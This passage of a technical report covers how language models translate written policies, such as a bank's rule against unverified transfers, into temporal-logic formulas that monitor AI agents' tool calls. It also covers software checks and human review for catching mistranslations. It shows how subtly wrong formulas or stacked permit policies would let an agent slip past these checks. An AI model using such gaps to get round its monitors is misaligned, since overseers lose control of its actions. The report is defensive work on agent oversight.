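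Per-sentence accuracy also understates the risk of an error somewhere in a whole policy. If a model translates each rule correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 54% chance of translating all 20 rules in a handbook correctly. At 90% per rule, the chance is 12%.

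## Which ways of using a language model make its drafts more reliable?

Even rare errors add up over a whole handbook, so a bank may want more than a single draft of each formula from a model. The table compares the main ways to make drafts more reliable, and a bank can combine them.

| Design | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks a rule form and ordinary code writes the formula | malformed formulas, misplaced brackets, a missing "always" | the wrong form or the wrong tool |
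| A grammar limits what the model can write | malformed formulas | any mistake that is still well formed |
| The prompt includes similar rules with their formulas | mistakes with unfamiliar patterns | whatever is wrong in the examples |
| The model writes many drafts and the commonest meaning wins | occasional slips | a misreading that most drafts share |
| A person corrects the translation piece by piece | mistakes the person notices | mistakes the person misses |

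### Picking a rule form

When CaMeLoT, the plan checker, derives formulas from a user's request, its language model proposes one of ten typed forms, such as "precedence" or "response", and fills in the tool names. Ordinary code rejects the proposal if it is malformed or names an unknown tool. Otherwise, the code inserts the names into a stored CTL template, so the model never writes CTL itself. For the bank's transfer rule, the model could propose `precedence(verify_identity, transfer)`, which the code would turn into `AG(transfer → verify_identity_called)`.

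Nikolaou and colleagues compared this with asking four models to write CTL directly. They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle banking, travel, chat and office work. They counted an output as valid if it was well formed and used only names from the supplied list.

| Method | Valid outputs | Malformed | Unknown names | Tasks with only valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
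| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 182 of 655 | 54 | 419 | 12 of 97 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 574 of 612 | 16 | 22 | 79 of 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 493 of 494 | 0 | 1 | 96 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 551 of 554 | 2 | 1 | 94 of 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, typed forms | 182 of 182 | 0 | 0 | 97 of 97 |

(The number 182 appears twice by coincidence.)

The fairest comparison is between the two Haiku rows, where the typed forms prevented one invalid formula out of 494. Typed forms could have helped GPT-4.1 nano far more, mainly because it invented names, but the researchers tested them only with Haiku.

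A valid formula can still be wrong. In another test on the same 97 tasks, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the actions required by Haiku's proposals with those in the known solution, counting only actions that change something, such as sending a message. Every proposal was valid, but the required actions matched exactly in only 85 tasks (88%). Three more tasks counted as correct once the researchers allowed for actions that depend on a condition. The banking tasks had the lowest score, with 12 of 16 correct. These figures may be too high, because the test compares sets of actions, so a formula that puts the right actions in the wrong order would still count as correct.

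The third test checked the extracted formulas. For each of 20 cases, the researchers wrote one plan that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The formulas accepted all the good plans, rejected all the bad ones and were equivalent to formulas written by hand. But the researchers designed the cases around the ten forms, so the result shows only that the model can pick the right form when one fits.

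Some rules don't fit any form well. A call to the verification tool satisfies the precedence form even if the check finds no match, and no form expresses "verified, with no logout since". If the model picks the nearest form anyway, the formula is syntactically valid but doesn't mean the same thing as the rule.

### Grammars and retrieved examples

A bank that doesn't want to send its handbook to an outside company could run a small model on its own computers, but small models often write malformed formulas. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines several remedies that need no further training.

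One way to make drafts more reliable is *constrained decoding*. A language model writes a formula one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates, and constrained decoding removes the candidates that the grammar does not allow at that point. After `G(transfer →`, for example, the model could write `F` or a proposition, but not a closing bracket.

Another remedy is to retrieve similar examples for the model. LTLGUARD has a collection of 137 sentences with known formulas. It finds the examples most similar to the new rule and adds them to the prompt. Events in the collection are replaced with placeholders such as `atom_1`, so that the search finds sentences with a similar structure. If a draft is still malformed, the system sends the parser's error message back to the model.

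The table shows the share of 70 test sentences that four small models translated correctly, with the share of well-formed formulas in brackets.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3 Mini 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain prompt | 68.5% (95.7%) | 31.4% (51.4%) | 7.1% (10.0%) | 24.2% (47.1%) |
| grammar in the prompt | 34.2% (57.1%) | 5.7% (17.1%) | 1.4% (5.7%) | 11.4% (35.7%) |
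| the same, with constrained decoding | 50.0% (97.1%) | 27.1% (85.7%) | 5.7% (15.7%) | 15.7% (55.7%) |
| the same, with retrieved examples | 75.7% (95.7%) | 67.1% (92.8%) | 38.5% (87.1%) | 60.0% (90.0%) |
| decoding, examples and error messages, without the grammar in the prompt | 78.6% (97.1%) | 64.2% (92.8%) | 40.0% (78.5%) | 64.2% (91.4%) |

Putting the grammar in the prompt made every model less accurate. Adding constrained decoding recovered part of the loss, but every model still did worse than with the plain prompt. Adding retrieved examples then raised accuracy by 26 to 44 percentage points. Mistral 7B improved from 7% to 40% correct, with most of the gain coming from the examples. The researchers did not test constrained decoding by itself, so its separate effect is unclear.

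The benefit of giving the model examples depends on how closely they resemble the new rule. On a separate set of 36 difficult sentences, LTLGUARD with Qwen2.5 got 75.0% right. Andresel and colleagues then removed 15 examples with the same structure as sentences in the test, and the score fell to 50.0%. Accepting other plausible readings of ambiguous sentences raised that score to 63.9%.

Retrieved examples can also determine how the model interprets an ambiguous rule. One test sentence was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." When the prompt included a near-identical example, the model followed it and wrote `G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c)`. Without that example, the model wrote `G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c)`. Suppose a bank requires its agent to escalate if a customer's name and address do not match the records. If the name matches but the address doesn't, only the first formula requires escalation.

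When the researchers changed the formula stored with the example, the model's output changed with it. A bank could use this to make new drafts follow readings it has already approved, such as a weak "until", but any mistake in the collection would also carry over into new drafts.

The system GraFT applies a grammar during training instead. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that this helps the model with new kinds of sentences and reduces the training data needed from each field. GraFT also uses a separate language model, BERT, to replace the phrases for events with placeholders, and keeps the original phrases so that people can interpret the result.

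### Voting among many drafts

A model may translate the same sentence correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues reduce such errors by *equivalence voting*. Their system, which gives instructions to robots, prompts a language model for 20 explanations and paraphrases of an instruction. A second model, trained for translation, writes ten LTL formulas for each. The Spot library groups the 200 formulas by meaning, so equivalent formulas count together even if they are written differently. The system uses a formula from the largest group.

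| Test | One draft | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| directions on a street map | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| a robot tidying rooms | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| moving blocks on a table | 87.4% | 95.2% |

Voting works when few drafts make the same mistake. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a visit to A must be followed by a visit to B at the next step. One paraphrase of this instruction, "first, visit A; then, visit B", loses the condition and produces a different formula. The other paraphrases keep the condition, so that formula loses the vote.

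Wu and colleagues argue that a majority vote gives high confidence as long as the model is right more than half the time. If each draft has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of 200 drafts is right more than 99% of the time. But the model has to be right more than half the time on each sentence, and its average accuracy over many sentences can be above half even if some sentences fall below it. Suppose 70% of the drafts for the transfer rule use the strong until by mistake and 30% correctly use the weak one. A single draft then has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote among 200 will almost certainly choose the wrong formula.

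Drafts from one model are likely to share such mistakes because they all come from the same training data. Wu and colleagues' main example translates "Don't visit the black room before the orange room" as `¬black U orange`, which also requires a visit to the orange room. The extra requirement is harmless there because the drone has to visit the orange room anyway. But a model trained on many pairs like this may use the strong until whenever a rule contains "before", and its drafts of the bank's transfer rule would then all give the same wrong formula.

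### Withholding doubtful drafts

A system can withhold the winning formula when the evidence for it is weak. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores each draft on how suspicious it looks and returns only those below a threshold. The score averages two measures. The first is the share of repeated drafts that fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas. For the second, one language model translates the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original sentence.

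The threshold comes from *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that uses translations whose correctness is already known. Let *n* be the number of these translations and *e* the number of wrong ones that a given threshold would accept. The system picks the highest threshold for which

(*e* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable risk. With 199 known translations and a risk limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong ones. The extra 1 on each side allows for the new sentence. If the new sentence comes from the same source as the known ones, the expected chance that the system accepts a wrong formula for it is at most α.

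This guarantee limits the share of all sentences that end in an accepted error, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. If the system accepts only half of its drafts, a 5% limit allows up to 10% of the accepted formulas to be wrong. A bank with only 20 checked translations could not set a limit below 1/21, or about 4.8%. The guarantee no longer applies if the new rules differ in kind from the old ones, for example because they come from another department's handbook.

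The better the score separates correct drafts from wrong ones, the more drafts the system can accept. Suppose a translator gets 20% of drafts wrong, and at most 5% of all drafts may be both wrong and accepted. With a perfect score, the system could accept 85% of the drafts (all the correct ones plus a quarter of the wrong ones), compared with only 25% if the score carried no information.

Agreement between drafts is a fairly weak sign that a translation is correct. Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.2 with signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical measurements to LTL. Given a wrong translation and a correct one, the agreement measure rated the wrong one as more suspicious 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The back-translation measure did so 63.4% of the time. Both measures reached about 87% with a specially trained model and a logic for spatial relations.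 If all the drafts share a misreading, the agreement measure gives the wrong formula the best possible score.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method while the model is still writing the formula. At each step, the model proposes the next operator or proposition several times, and the system uses a calibrated cutoff to keep the plausible proposals. If more than one remains, the system asks a second model and keeps only the options that are plausible under both models. If more than one still remains, it asks the user. In one comparison, adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. But the user has to choose the next piece of a half-finished formula, which requires some knowledge of LTL.

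### Learning from disagreements

Voting discards the minority's formulas, although one of them may be right. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreements to improve the drafts. Two models each write two formulas in LTLf. Software then finds short runs that one formula accepts and the others reject, or the reverse. A language model judges whether each run fits the original sentence, and the models try again with these judgements. The method assumes that a language model can judge a concrete run more easily than it can write a complete formula.

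Saha and colleagues report gains of 8 to 18 percentage points over an earlier system, AdaRule. But compared with giving the same models five examples and taking a single draft, the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 5.4 points better across six test sets.

Ambiguous English limits the method, as one pair of test sets shows. In some sentences, such as "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there", it is unclear whether "first" forbids an earlier visit to B. The reference formulas allow one. NEUROSTAR scored 75.8% on a set that included such sentences and 100% once the researchers removed them. Its errors therefore came from the ambiguous sentences, where comparing drafts had not revealed which reading the reference used. NEUROSTAR also stops as soon as all its formulas are equivalent, even if they are all wrong. The researchers accept this because they found that the models were much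 more likely to all be right than all be wrong.

Comparing drafts may be more useful for long rules. The four drafts had the same meaning for 87% of a set of robot instructions averaging nine words, but for only 25% of 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws, which averaged 273 words. The process produced a final formula for all but one of the sections. There were no reference formulas, so reviewers checked 106 of the formulas by looking at one of the shortest runs that violated each. For 89 of these formulas, a majority agreed that the run also broke the law.

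This check can reveal that a formula is too strong, but not that it is too weak. One section requires drivers to pull over when an emergency vehicle approaches and stay there until it has passed. NEUROSTAR's formula has the form:

`G(approaching → F(pulled_over ∧ (pulled_over W passed)))`

The original also has an exception for police directions. A driver who ignores an ambulance and parks at the roadside an hour later satisfies this formula, because the ambulance has passed by then. Saha and colleagues cite the formula as an example of the system's strengths, and identify missing propositions as the system's main weakness. For a section that lists several kinds of aggressive driving, the formula was simply `G ¬aggressive_driving`.

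### Correcting a translation piece by piece

Matthias Cosler and colleagues published an earlier tool, nl2spec, in 2023. It divides a requirement into fragments, shows the formula for each, and lets the user correct them before the model produces the whole formula. For the transfer rule, the user might see "until identity is verified" translated as a strong until and change only that fragment's formula.

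LTLGUARD's 36 difficult sentences came from the nl2spec project. According to Andresel and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex translated 44.4% of them correctly at first and 86.1% after users made corrections. GPT-3.5 improved from 33.3% to 58.3%. Both models are long out of date, but the gain for Codex is larger than any from voting in SELP. A person can identify which reading the rule's author meant, which generating more drafts cannot do. The method works only if the person understands the fragments well enough to see what is wrong.

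### Dogwood's translation service

AWS released Dogwood, its policy language for agents' tool calls, in August 2026. AWS also offers a service that translates written rules into Dogwood. Amazon describes four steps:

1. **Split** the document into single rules, each about a particular tool or set of tools.
2. **Route** each rule, setting aside those that Dogwood cannot enforce.
3. **Translate** the remaining rules, using a list of the agent's tools with their inputs and outputs.
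4. **Validate** each result with Dogwood's own command-line tools. If validation fails, the service translates the rule again with the error messages in view, up to a fixed number of times.

Routing comes before translation so that a rule Dogwood can't express does not become a valid policy that enforces something else.

One of Amazon's examples is close to the bank's transfer rule. It forbids a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified for the same account in the last 15 minutes. With shortened names, the service produces:

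```
permit (principal, action == "initiate_transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 15m "verify_identity"::response {
    input.account: context.input.account,
    output.verified: true
  }
};
```

In this report's notation, the condition is `O≤15m verified(a)`, where `a` is the account in the transfer request. The word `response` and the line `output.verified: true` mean that only a successful check counts. The line above that one requires the two accounts to match.

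Validation checks that a policy is well formed and that all its names exist. It would not catch a missing `output.verified: true`, an omission that would let a failed identity check unlock transfers. It would also miss a policy that compared the verified account with the receiving account by mistake, since that is also a valid field. Amounts in the wrong unit would pass too. For example, if the refund tool counts in cents, a rule meant for refunds above $500 that contains `amount > 500` would apply to refunds above $5.

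A model can get better feedback when its draft can be checked against a formal target for what the policy should mean. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system for Cedar, AWS's older policy language, that sets this target from reviewed material before the model writes a policy. If a draft fails to meet the target, the system sends the model repair instructions and any counterexample. On 200 cases, 89.0% of its policies were equivalent to the reference, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote policies directly. However, a mistake in the target would carry over into the policy. Cedar's rules also concern single requests, so the result may not extend to rules about the order of events.

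*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar loop for Cedar, in which one critic rejects invalid or contradictory policies and returns feedback to the model. AWS also uses mathematical analysis when developers write Cedar policies, but that analysis is unavailable for Dogwood's temporal conditions.

### A prohibition written as a permit

Amazon's transfer rule is a prohibition, but the service translates it as a conditional permit. This works only while no other policy permits the same transfer, because a request needs only one matching permit if no "forbid" policy matches. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains this for Cedar, and Dogwood uses the same principle.

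Suppose the bank adds a rule that allows transfers only between 9:00 and 17:00. Amazon's service turns a similar rule about refunds into a conditional permit. If it did the same with this rule, either permit would be enough to allow a transfer, so an unverified caller could transfer money at noon. The table shows how different combinations behave.

| Policies on transfers | Verified caller | Unverified caller |
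|---|---|---|
| permit if verified | allowed | blocked |
| permit if verified; permit from 9:00 to 17:00 | allowed | allowed from 9:00 to 17:00 |
| permit if verified; permit always | allowed | allowed |
| forbid unless verified; permit always | allowed | blocked |

The third combination could easily arise by accident. AWS advises developers who write a "forbid" policy, such as a limit on the number of transfers, to pair it with a plain permit for the same tool. Amazon's example document contains both the identity rule and a limit of $50,000 on transfers in 12 hours, which becomes a "forbid". A developer who followed the advice for the limit would add a plain permit that cancels the identity check. The policies would still pass validation, because each is valid by itself.

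The last row is the safer translation, because adding another permit cannot weaken it. Amazon's service uses this form for its rule about refunds above $500. The bank still needs a permit too. AWS also offers a log-only mode, which records the decisions a policy would produce without enforcing them. But this would reveal the missing identity check only if an unverified transfer came up during the trial and somebody noticed it was logged as allowed.

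### Decisions for the rule's owner

A translator can settle an ambiguity without anyone at the bank choosing the meaning. Amazon's $50,000 limit applies to money "transferred", which leaves unclear whether failed attempts count. The service's translation adds up requests, which Amazon considers the safer reading for a limit. The meaning of "request" still needs checking, because Amazon's guide says denied attempts count, while AWS's documentation says the system records a request event for each *authorised* request.

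Amazon advises rule writers to make the text precise before translation. They should say whether a rule concerns attempts or successful outcomes, replace "recently" with a period of time, specify whether "three transfers per hour" means per customer or per account, and distinguish "more than three" from "at least three". Amazon's service returns each translated policy beside its source sentence, and the document's owner has to judge whether the two agree.

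The owner also has to decide what to do with the rules that the service sets aside and which parts of the handbook to submit. Amazon recommends removing background and commentary before translation, but if an exception to a rule appears only in a removed passage, the service will translate the rule without the exception.

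## What can software check in a draft formula?

Dogwood's validation checks only a formula's grammar and names, but software can also analyse its meaning. Most of the checks below use a *satisfiability solver*, a program that returns a trace that makes a given formula true, if one exists. In the table, f is a draft formula and g is a second draft of the same rule.

| Question | The solver looks for a trace of | If no such trace exists |
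|---|---|---|
| Can any run obey the rule? | `f` | the rule is impossible to obey |
| Can any run break it? | `¬f` | the rule forbids nothing |
| Can a run obey all the rules? | `f₁ ∧ f₂ ∧ …` | the rules conflict |
| Does the rule add anything? | the other rules, with `¬f` | the rule is redundant |
| Does every part of it matter? | `f ∧ ¬f′`, where f′ is f with one part replaced | that part has no effect |
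| Do two drafts agree? | `(f ∧ ¬g) ∨ (¬f ∧ g)` | the drafts are equivalent |

A model checker can serve as the solver, as in the tests that compare drafts with a reference formula. In *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking*, Rozier and Vardi use the model checker to check `¬f` against every possible trace, so any counterexample is a trace that satisfies `f`.

### Grammar and names

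The simplest checks don't need a solver. A parser rejects a formula with a missing bracket, and comparing each name against a list of known propositions catches the misspelled `verifed` in `G(transfer → O verifed)`. AWS builds such a list for Cedar from the descriptions of the agent's tools, according to its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

Software can also look for names that no rule uses. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes ARc (Automated Reasoning checks), an Amazon service that turns policy documents into logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. Its linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, reports unused variables. If the bank has defined `charge_approved` and no formula contains it, the refund rule is probably missing its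 condition.

### Rules that no run obeys, or that no run breaks

Suppose the handbook requires every conversation to include an identity check and a data-protection notice, and a model drafts `F(verified ∧ notice)`. This formula requires both events at the same position, but the bank's traces have one event per position, so no run can satisfy it. The correct version is `F verified ∧ F notice`.

The solver finds this fault only if it is also given the formula `G ¬(verified ∧ notice)`, which rules out traces in which both events happen at once. Without that formula, it returns such a trace. Most of the checks need background facts like this one.

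The solver must also check the formula on the right kind of trace, finite or infinite. "Send a reminder now and at every other step" could become `reminder ∧ G(reminder → (X ¬reminder ∧ X X reminder))`. An infinite trace can satisfy this formula, but a finite trace can't, because each reminder requires another two steps later. Saha and colleagues use a formula of this form to show how LTL and LTLf differ. They removed 18 reference pairs (5.7%) from four published test sets because the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces.

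*LTL Satisfiability Checking* recommends also testing each formula's negation, because a formula that no run can break is certainly a mistake. This test would catch `G(check → ¬modify)`, the money-laundering rule without its inner G.

Some formulas that can never be violated are harder to spot. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) gives the example `p U ¬(r ∧ q)`, where r means that x is below 5 and q means that x is above 10. Since r and q are never both true, the "until" is satisfied immediately, whatever p means. An LTL solver treats r and q as unrelated, so someone has to add the fact that they can't both be true.

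### Rules that conflict

Rules that make sense individually may be impossible to obey together. For example, one department might require the agent to notify the customer immediately after an escalation, while another might require it to close the chat immediately after an escalation. The draft formulas are `G(escalated → X notified)` and `G(escalated → X closed)`.

A solver finds no conflict, because a run without an escalation satisfies both formulas. To expose the conflict, the bank has to add `F escalated`, which requires an escalation to happen at some point. No trace then satisfies all three formulas. The two departments probably meant "soon after" rather than "at the next step".

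Andresel and colleagues tested LTLGUARD's conflict check on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The solver BLACK reported the conflict. It also returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a smaller set of the formulas that conflict on their own.

The researchers then reworded the second requirement in five ways. One rewording gave the correct formulas. Two others, including "requests shall not be granted", became `G ¬request`, which forbids requests altogether. The solver still reported a conflict, but it was between `G ¬request` and `F request`, so the core pointed to the mistranslation. For the last two, one set-up translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or", which hid the conflict. Ordinary code can join formulas without error, so a language model doesn't need to do it. One set of requirements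 is too little evidence to estimate how many real conflicts the check would find.

A large rule set can contain several conflicts, so Barnat and colleagues look for all the smallest conflicting subsets. In one of their examples, the first requirement is that requests for cabin heating keep coming and the heater responds to each one. This conflicts with a second requirement, that the heater has a finite amount of fuel, and separately with a third, that requests stop for good after an override, so fixing one conflict can leave the other.

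Exceptions elsewhere in a document produce the same kind of conflict. An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's refund policy, which first says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. It later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation included both rules but did not encode that one limits the other. The conflict appeared only when a test question described a passenger refused boarding on a flight that operated. ARc then reported the situation as impossible and named the two rules.

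### Rules that add nothing

Barnat and colleagues call a rule redundant if the other rules already imply it. Redundancy may just mean that the handbook states the same requirement twice, but it can also reveal that a draft formula leaves out part of the written rule. Suppose the bank requires two supervisors to approve refunds above $5,000, and the draft is `G(huge_refund → charge_approved)`. Every huge refund is also a big one, so the existing refund rule implies the draft. The bank meant the new rule to be stricter, so the redundancy shows that the draft is missing the requirement for two supervisors.

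The absence of an expected redundancy is informative too. Barnat and colleagues present one requirement as following from two others:

- **first premise:** "eventually", signal p, when present, stays until signal q appears, `F(p → (p U q))`
- **second premise:** p occurs infinitely often, `G F p`
- **conclusion:** q occurs infinitely often, `G F q`

The conclusion does not follow from the formulas as printed. If p comes and goes forever and q never appears, any moment without p makes the first premise true. The argument works if the first premise begins with `F G` instead of `F`. A solver would have returned this run as a counterexample, exposing the missing "always" (`G`).

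### Parts of a rule that have no effect

Satisfiability is a weak test for conditional rules. Suppose a model drafts the dispute rule with "and" in place of "or": `G(opened → F(resolved ∧ escalated))`. The two outcomes can't share a position, so the agent can never meet the duty, but any run without a dispute satisfies the formula. (Rozier and Vardi describe a formula of this shape as unsatisfiable when its second half is contradictory, which overlooks those runs.)

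Vacuity detection catches this. Ilan Beer and colleagues devised a method for it, which Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalised in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*. Their concern was that a model checker explains a failure with a counterexample but usually gives no reason for a success. The basic algorithm has three steps:

1. Confirm that the system satisfies the formula.
2. Replace one part of the formula with "false", or with "true" if the part lies under an odd number of negations. (The left side of an implication counts as negated.) This makes the formula at least as strong as before.
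3. Check the new formula. If the system still satisfies it, the replaced part made no difference.

Here is the algorithm applied to the correct dispute rule, `G(opened → F(resolved ∨ escalated))`, and a model of the agent:

| Part | Replacement | New formula | If the model satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `F(resolved ∨ escalated)` | false | `G ¬opened` | the agent never opens a dispute |
| `escalated` | false | `G(opened → F resolved)` | the agent resolves every dispute |
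| `opened` | true | `G F(resolved ∨ escalated)` | resolutions or escalations keep happening, with or without a dispute |

The first result suggests a mistake in the model or in the definition of `opened`. The second may be good news. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that users do not regard every vacuity as a problem. Vacuity is normal in a single conversation because most customers open no dispute. But if the transfer rule holds vacuously in every conversation for a month, the bank should check whether its monitor has the right name for the transfer tool.

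A rule author who doesn't yet have a model of the agent can still test the formula alone, using the method in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues. The method replaces part of the formula with a new proposition x, which can be true or false at any point in a trace, and uses a solver to look for a trace that satisfies the original formula but not the new one. If no such trace exists, the part has no effect in any system. The paper proves that a formula contains such a part exactly when every system that satisfies the formula does so vacuously.

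This test catches the faulty translation of the rule on disclosing customers' details, `G ¬disclosed ∧ G(disclosed → F notified)`. No trace that satisfies this formula contains a disclosure, so every such trace still satisfies it when x replaces `notified`. The solver therefore reports that `notified` has no effect.

### Comparing two drafts

The equivalence test that researchers use to score drafts against a reference formula can also compare two drafts that different models wrote independently. Suppose f is `¬transfer W verified` and g is `¬transfer U verified`. For `f ∧ ¬g`, the solver might return a run that contains only a balance lookup. For `¬f ∧ g`, it finds no run, so g is strictly stronger than f. A reviewer can judge the balance-lookup run, called a distinguishing trace, without reading either formula.

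This check also depends on background facts. Unless the formulas given to the solver state that each position holds one event, it will report that FRET's version of the transfer rule differs from `¬transfer W verified`.

The same comparison shows how an amendment changes a policy. In AWS's Cedar example, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the block to orders of more than 200 items. The new policy allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, so the analysis reports it as more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

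ARc compares drafts whenever it checks a chatbot's answer. Three language models translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver measures how far the translations agree. If they differ, ARc can show two of them with a set of values that fits one and not the other. An and colleagues tested it on 563 answers about policy documents, three times each:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) |
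|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| ARc, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 |
| three language-model judges that must agree | 366 | 30 |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", because only 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100% on that measure. Of the answers ARc approved, 5.6% were wrong, and it withheld approval from 85% of correct answers. In a smaller test on the Ryanair policy, correcting the rules by hand raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. The corrections took several hours, and the team had used about two-thirds of the test questions while making them.

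ARc's rules describe a single situation, without temporal operators. The linter and the comparison of independent drafts also work for LTL, except that a trace, rather than a set of values, shows where two drafts differ. ARc's accuracy figures don't carry over to LTL, because the test included no formulas about sequences of events. To express "no transfer until identity is verified", ARc would need a variable like `verified_before_transfer`, and whoever sets its value would have to determine the order of events. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) acknowledges that a similar system for dialysis machines also loses information about time, because it reduces "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" to a condition on the current state.

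### Rules that the agent cannot guarantee

A rule set may be satisfiable only if other people cooperate. *Realizability* is the stronger requirement that the agent have a strategy for obeying every rule no matter what the customer and the tools do. To check it, the rule author first divides the propositions into those the agent controls and those its surroundings control.

Take the dispute rule with a new rule, "Never escalate without the customer's consent":

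- `G(opened → F(resolved ∨ escalated))`
- `G(escalated → O consent)`

The agent controls `escalated`. The customer controls `opened` and `consent`, and the dispute tool controls `resolved`, since it may return an error every time. The rules are satisfiable because they all hold when the customer opens a dispute and consents, and the agent escalates it. But if the customer opens a dispute and refuses consent, and the tool never resolves it, the agent breaks the second rule by escalating or the first by never escalating. The rule set is therefore unrealizable, and a monitor would flag the agent for a fault in the handbook.

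How the propositions are divided between the agent and its environment can change whether the rules are realizable. The agent makes the tool call that opens a dispute, so an author might assign `opened` to the agent. The rules then become realizable, because the agent can satisfy them by never opening a dispute. To rule this out, the bank would have to require the agent to open a dispute whenever a customer asks.

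Letting a refusal end the duty, as in `G(opened → F(resolved ∨ escalated ∨ refused))`, still leaves the formula unrealizable, because the customer might never answer. The bank could instead let the agent close a dispute once it has asked for consent. The agent can always do that, though the bank would also want a waiting period so that the agent doesn't close the dispute immediately after asking.

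A realizability check also catches a mistake that the earlier checks miss. `¬transfer U verified` is satisfiable and breakable, and every part of it matters, but it requires a successful identity check in every conversation, and the agent can't force a customer to pass one. The weak-until version is realizable because the agent can always decline to make a transfer. The check would not have caught the same mistake in CaMeLoT's rule S1, because there the agent makes the proposition true by calling a tool.

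### How much computing the checks need

The worst-case costs of these checks differ greatly:

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| checking a CTL formula against a given model | proportional to formula length times model size |
| LTL satisfiability (also on finite traces) | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL satisfiability | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL realizability and synthesis | 2EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE-complete means that the memory required grows polynomially with the formula's length, but every known method can take exponential time. Redundancy, equivalence and Fisman and colleagues' vacuity test all reduce to satisfiability, so they belong in the same row. CTL is fast to check against a model but harder than LTL to check for conflicts, which affects the bank if it includes its handover rule. Synthesis, which decides whether a strategy exists for the agent and constructs it if so, can take doubly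 exponential time. For a formula of length n, that is on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) steps, a 309-digit number when n = 10.

These are worst cases, and a bank's rules are mostly short. If the solver has to track one yes-or-no fact for each of 20 rules, such as whether a dispute is pending, there are about a million combinations, which a modern solver can handle. But its speed is hard to predict. Rozier and Vardi compared 30 ways of encoding formulas for a model checker and found that none was always best, so their tool runs several in parallel and takes the first answer.

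The number of checks can be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of each one. Twenty rules have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, any of which might conflict. Barnat and colleagues avoid most of these checks, because every subset of a consistent set is consistent, and adding rules to a conflicting set can't remove the conflict. ARc produced 1,467 rules from a real 274-page document, which form more than a million pairs. For realizability, a bank could start with small groups of rules about the same events. If the agent can't guarantee the rules in one group, it can't guarantee the whole set, though passing every group doesn't prove that the whole set is realizable.

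### A wrong formula that passes every check

All of these checks can pass on a formula that misstates its rule. `F verified → (¬transfer U verified)`, the faulty version of the transfer rule that treats it as a case of absence, does well on each:

| Check | Result for the faulty formula |
|---|---|
| grammar and names | correct |
| some run obeys it | a conversation with no transfer |
| some run breaks it | a transfer, then a verification |
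| no conflict with the dispute and refund rules | a balance lookup alone obeys all three |
| not redundant | "transfer, verify" obeys the other two rules but breaks this one |
| every part matters | replacing any part changes the meaning |
| the agent can guarantee it | by never making a transfer |

Yet the formula allows an agent to make any number of transfers without ever verifying anyone. Comparing it with a second draft would reveal the fault only if the second draft did not share it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* describes consistency and similar signals as proxies that do not directly measure whether a formula is faithful to the original requirement. A solver would find the fault at once if asked for a run that satisfies the formula and contains a transfer but no verification. However, a person who knows what the bank wants has to think of that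 query.

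## How do people check a formula against the rule, and how well do they do it?

Software misses most faulty formulas. NeuroNL2LTL, a trained translator from English to LTL, has a filter that rejects formulas that are malformed, impossible to obey or impossible to break. Quansah and Bonnah found that the filter caught only 28.4% of the wrong formulas. Somebody who knows what the rule is for has to catch the rest, and experiments suggest that reading the formula is a poor way to do it.

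### Reading a formula and judging what it allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to judge formulas that controlled a team in a game of capture the flag. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, an extension of LTL. For each formula, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some plan that obeyed it would lose, or no plan could obey it. A bank's reviewer must similarly decide whether an agent could obey a formula and still do something the bank forbids.

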